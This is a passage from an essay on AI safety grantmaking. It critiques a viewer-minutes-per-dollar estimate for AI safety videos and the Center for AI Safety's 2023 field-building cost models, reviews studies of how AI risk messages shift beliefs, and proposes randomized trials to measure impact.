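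Michael Trazzi, who runs The Inside View and posts clips on TikTok, disputed both the data and the weights. Abramovitch had listed Trazzi's clips at 18 minutes per dollar, using an estimate of watch time because he had asked Trazzi for minutes but received only views. With the correct watch time, Trazzi got 160 minutes per dollar, even after accepting Abramovitch's higher figure for his costs. Abramovitch also gave the clips a combined quality weight of 0.1. Trazzi first proposed 2.0, then halved it to 1.0 after another commenter doubted that people scrolling through TikTok absorb much. Multiplied by these weights, Abramovitch's original figure becomes 1.8 adjusted minutes per dollar and Trazzi's stays at 160, a difference of almost 90 times.

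Abramovitch observed that creators generally wanted him to choose methods that gave them better numbers. That is a good reason to distrust their weights, but less reason to distrust their data, which others can check against screenshots. Rational Animations corrected its costs upwards, which lowered its score.

The estimates also depend heavily on whether revenue is subtracted from cost. Abramovitch put the cost of Cognitive Revolution at $750,000 and subtracted $500,000 in revenue, which triples its minutes per dollar. If the podcast had earned $750,000, its net cost would have been zero and the ratio would have been undefined. A funder would do better to ask how many extra minutes its grant would buy, because a podcast that already covers its costs may make the same episodes without the grant.

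The host of Doom Debates objected that a young channel spends money now to build an audience later, so an estimate made at one point in time favours older channels. Abramovitch left out future growth because every creator would predict a lot of it. Both points are reasonable, so a funder could ask new channels for a dated forecast, as with the milestones for MacArthur's grants, and check it a year later.

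### How far the weights can move a score

Suppose the correct value of each of the three weights could be anywhere from half to double its stated value. The true score could then be anywhere from an eighth of the published score to eight times it, a 64-fold range.

Such extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, because some will cancel out. But a ranking compares two channels, so it depends on six weights. Suppose the true value of each weight is equally likely to be half, equal to, or double its stated value, and that channel A scores twice as high as channel B on the stated weights. Of the 729 possible combinations of errors, B is better in 168 (23%) and the two are equal in 126 (17%), so A is ahead only 60% of the time. Errors common to both channels would make the ranking more reliable, while bad data on minutes or costs would make it less so.

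Abramovitch created the audience category and gave Miles's viewers a high weight after asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. Abramovitch had found about 46 of the 50 at Mox, a venue in San Francisco, and at a regular social event, and he acknowledged that this favoured people close to AI safety. Trazzi added that Miles had been almost the only AI safety YouTuber for years, so people who joined the field in that period would naturally name him.

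Coefficient Giving's career surveys have the same difficulty. The three people are evidence that Miles influenced some careers, but they don't show that his average viewer is worth 12 average people, or three viewers of Rational Animations, whose audience scored 4. Advertising rates would be a more independent guide, as Drew Spartz of AI Species suggested, because advertisers lose money if they misjudge an audience. However, an advertiser may pay more for a rich viewer than for a poor student who would make an excellent researcher.

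### The Center for AI Safety's models of 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, had commissioned more elaborate models two years earlier. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers events and prizes for people already working in machine learning, and a companion model covers student programmes. Both models use the quality-adjusted research year as their unit. This is a year of work done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (the study of how to make AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them).

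In the simplest example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years. That is 0.02 × 58, or 1.16 research years per student and 11.6 in all. The model assumes that without the programme they would have done nothing relevant to safety, so all 11.6 years count as its benefit, or 58 per million dollars. The full models add weights for the type of researcher, ability, topic, productivity, the chance of leaving AI and how soon the work happens:

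| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9M | 43 | 4.7 |
| The centre's summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| A student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| A prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| A workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
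| A social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| For comparison, a very able scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

According to these figures, a conference social is about 170 times as cost-effective as paying an excellent scientist to work on safety. The modellers did not recommend spending everything on socials, which are hard to scale up. But their estimate of 150 years of research from roughly 300 guests means that each guest adds half a year on average, after an event that cost about $15 per person. The modellers counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes and gave a professor ten times the weight of a research scientist. They also assumed that each guest would shift very slightly towards safety topics, though no one measured this.

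Budgets were the firmest inputs, and attendance was a rough count. The rest came mainly from surveys of practitioners and the centre's staff. The modellers admitted that they had taken most assumptions second-hand after brief thought, then adjusted them to be consistent. Organisers of the Atlas Fellowship were too busy to supply figures, so the modellers guessed and tried to be generous. They also assumed that research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay. The student group ranks first among the four student programmes if that rate is much higher, and ties for last if it is very low. Plausible disagreements about which topics matter can change a result by a factor of a thousand.

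The modellers deserve credit for reporting that their estimates rated the centre's own summer course poorly, although the centre had already replaced the course. Their best suggestion was to replace the most important guess in the estimates with a measurement, by comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of similar people who didn't take part.

### Minutes are an output

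A viewer minute shows that someone probably had a video on, but it doesn't measure whether they understood it, changed their mind or did anything about AI. One commenter compared adjusted viewer minutes to the number of bednets distributed rather than the number of malaria cases averted. Another commenter, Lucia, wanted the model to extend to changes in knowledge and behaviour. Martin Percy, who makes interactive films, said the title should have asked about the cost per view.

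The bednet comparison is slightly generous to the videos. Trials have established that bednets prevent malaria, so a charity that counts nets can use those trials to estimate how much malaria its nets prevent. There is no equivalent result for AI safety videos.

The limited evidence on what viewers do after watching suggests that minutes watched are a poor guide to their actions. Trazzi reported that a video by the channel Siliconversations led to about 2,000 emails to politicians from 80,000 views, or one email per 40 views. The whole video was about sending emails. A collaboration between Rational Animations and the campaign group ControlAI led to fewer emails despite many more views. A funder who wanted emails would have chosen badly by paying for minutes watched, and would still have to find out whether the emails influenced any politician.

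### Measured effects of AI risk messages

Several studies have measured whether such messages change beliefs, but none tracked effects on careers or policy. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a roughly hour-long talk and discussion at Harvard. Attendees estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it.

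The results suggest that the event moved some newcomers, at least for the evening. But Soares was both the speaker and a co-author, there was no control group, and half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the comparison. People may also feel they ought to give a higher number after hearing an hour of argument, even anonymously. The audience was also unusual, since 93% agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

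The Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about existential risks, surveyed 500 American and Dutch participants before and after they read an article or watched a video. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In a comment on the video estimate, the group's founder used a lasting conversion rate of 22% from its research to calculate that its media work had changed the minds of about 1.8 million people. That implies an audience of about 8 million, a figure he based mostly on circulation and thought might be too high. Paid survey participants have to look at the article, but newspaper subscribers may skip it. If only one in ten subscribers read it, the total would fall to 180,000.

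Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* tested short explainers on 100 participants. After a three-minute article on superintelligence, 52% became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% became more supportive of federal regulation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and argues that hearing about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raises concern more than hearing about extinction. In *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the research firm Engagious reports on focus groups whose members registered their reactions to messages as they listened. It recommends starting with present harms such as lost jobs, moving on to the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, and only then raising catastrophe.

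These tests can help a creator write a better script, but they can't measure how much a minute of video is worth, because a message that people like may not affect what they do a month later.

Two experiments offer stronger designs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of three warnings about technology or a news article about AI that doesn't mention existential risk. The group that read the article shows how much answers change when people merely read something about AI. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), a registered experiment on AI and the labour market, randomly assigned people to different videos and recorded both their beliefs and whether they then signed up for training. An evaluator of AI safety videos could include a similar comparison group, record what viewers do as well as what they believe, and contact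 everyone again after six months.

### How people have used the estimate

Abramovitch wrote that the post shouldn't cause large shifts in funding. Its clearest use so far is promotional. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* offers 20 people three months of paid work and opens by claiming that each dollar spent on AI safety videos yields about 120 viewer minutes. Chen had already mentioned a possible fellowship at Mox when he introduced the estimate, so the idea didn't come from the results. The figure describes channels that had found an audience, and 20 beginners will probably do much worse on average. A commenter had warned that anyone judging videos as a type of project must include failed channels.

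The same commenter expected the estimate to be a useful reference for some applications to the EA Infrastructure Fund. Neither a grant decision based on it nor a 2026 update seems to be public.

### The five checks

Contribution analysis and outcome harvesting start from an observed change, whereas the video model can score videos without evidence that viewers even remembered them. A funder can therefore use it to rank options before any results exist. The model is also unusually easy to criticise. Miles could identify the exact cells he thought were wrong, and readers could enter their own weights in a copy of the spreadsheet, neither of which is possible with a grantmaker's general impression.

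| Check | Video estimate | How to do better |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fixed in advance | Partly: one formula for all channels, but the audience weight followed from what people said about Miles | Set the weights and a minimum score before collecting data |
| Disinterested evidence | Partly: view counts are public, but creators supplied other data and the evaluators help to fund videos | Have outsiders set the weights without knowing the channels' scores |
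| Denominator counted | Partly: it covered weak videos on each channel but no failed channels | Include every channel that received a grant |
| Rival explanations tested | No, it assumed the effect on viewers | Randomly assign people to videos and follow them up |
| Bad verdict able to change funding | Unclear | State which score would end a grant |

### Videos or workshops

In the invented example, suppose the second series of workshops would cost $300,000, and the organiser offers to make videos with the money instead. The foundation guessed earlier that 15% of the 180 participants would start AI safety work if they attended a workshop, and 5% would if they didn't. That is 18 additional people, at a cost of about $17,000 each.

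At 120 minutes per dollar, people would watch the videos for a total of 36 million minutes. If each viewer watched for 20 minutes, that would be 1.8 million people. The videos would then match the workshops if they brought one viewer in 100,000 into the field. The foundation doesn't know whether the true rate is ten times higher or ten times lower, and it couldn't find out by surveying a few thousand viewers.

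A small trial could at least measure an earlier step, whether a video leads more students to apply to the workshops. The organiser could choose 40 universities at random from a list of 80, pay to promote one video to their students, and count applications from both groups of universities over the next two months. If students at the chosen universities submitted no more applications than students at the other 40, the foundation would have little reason to spend the $300,000 on videos to recruit students.
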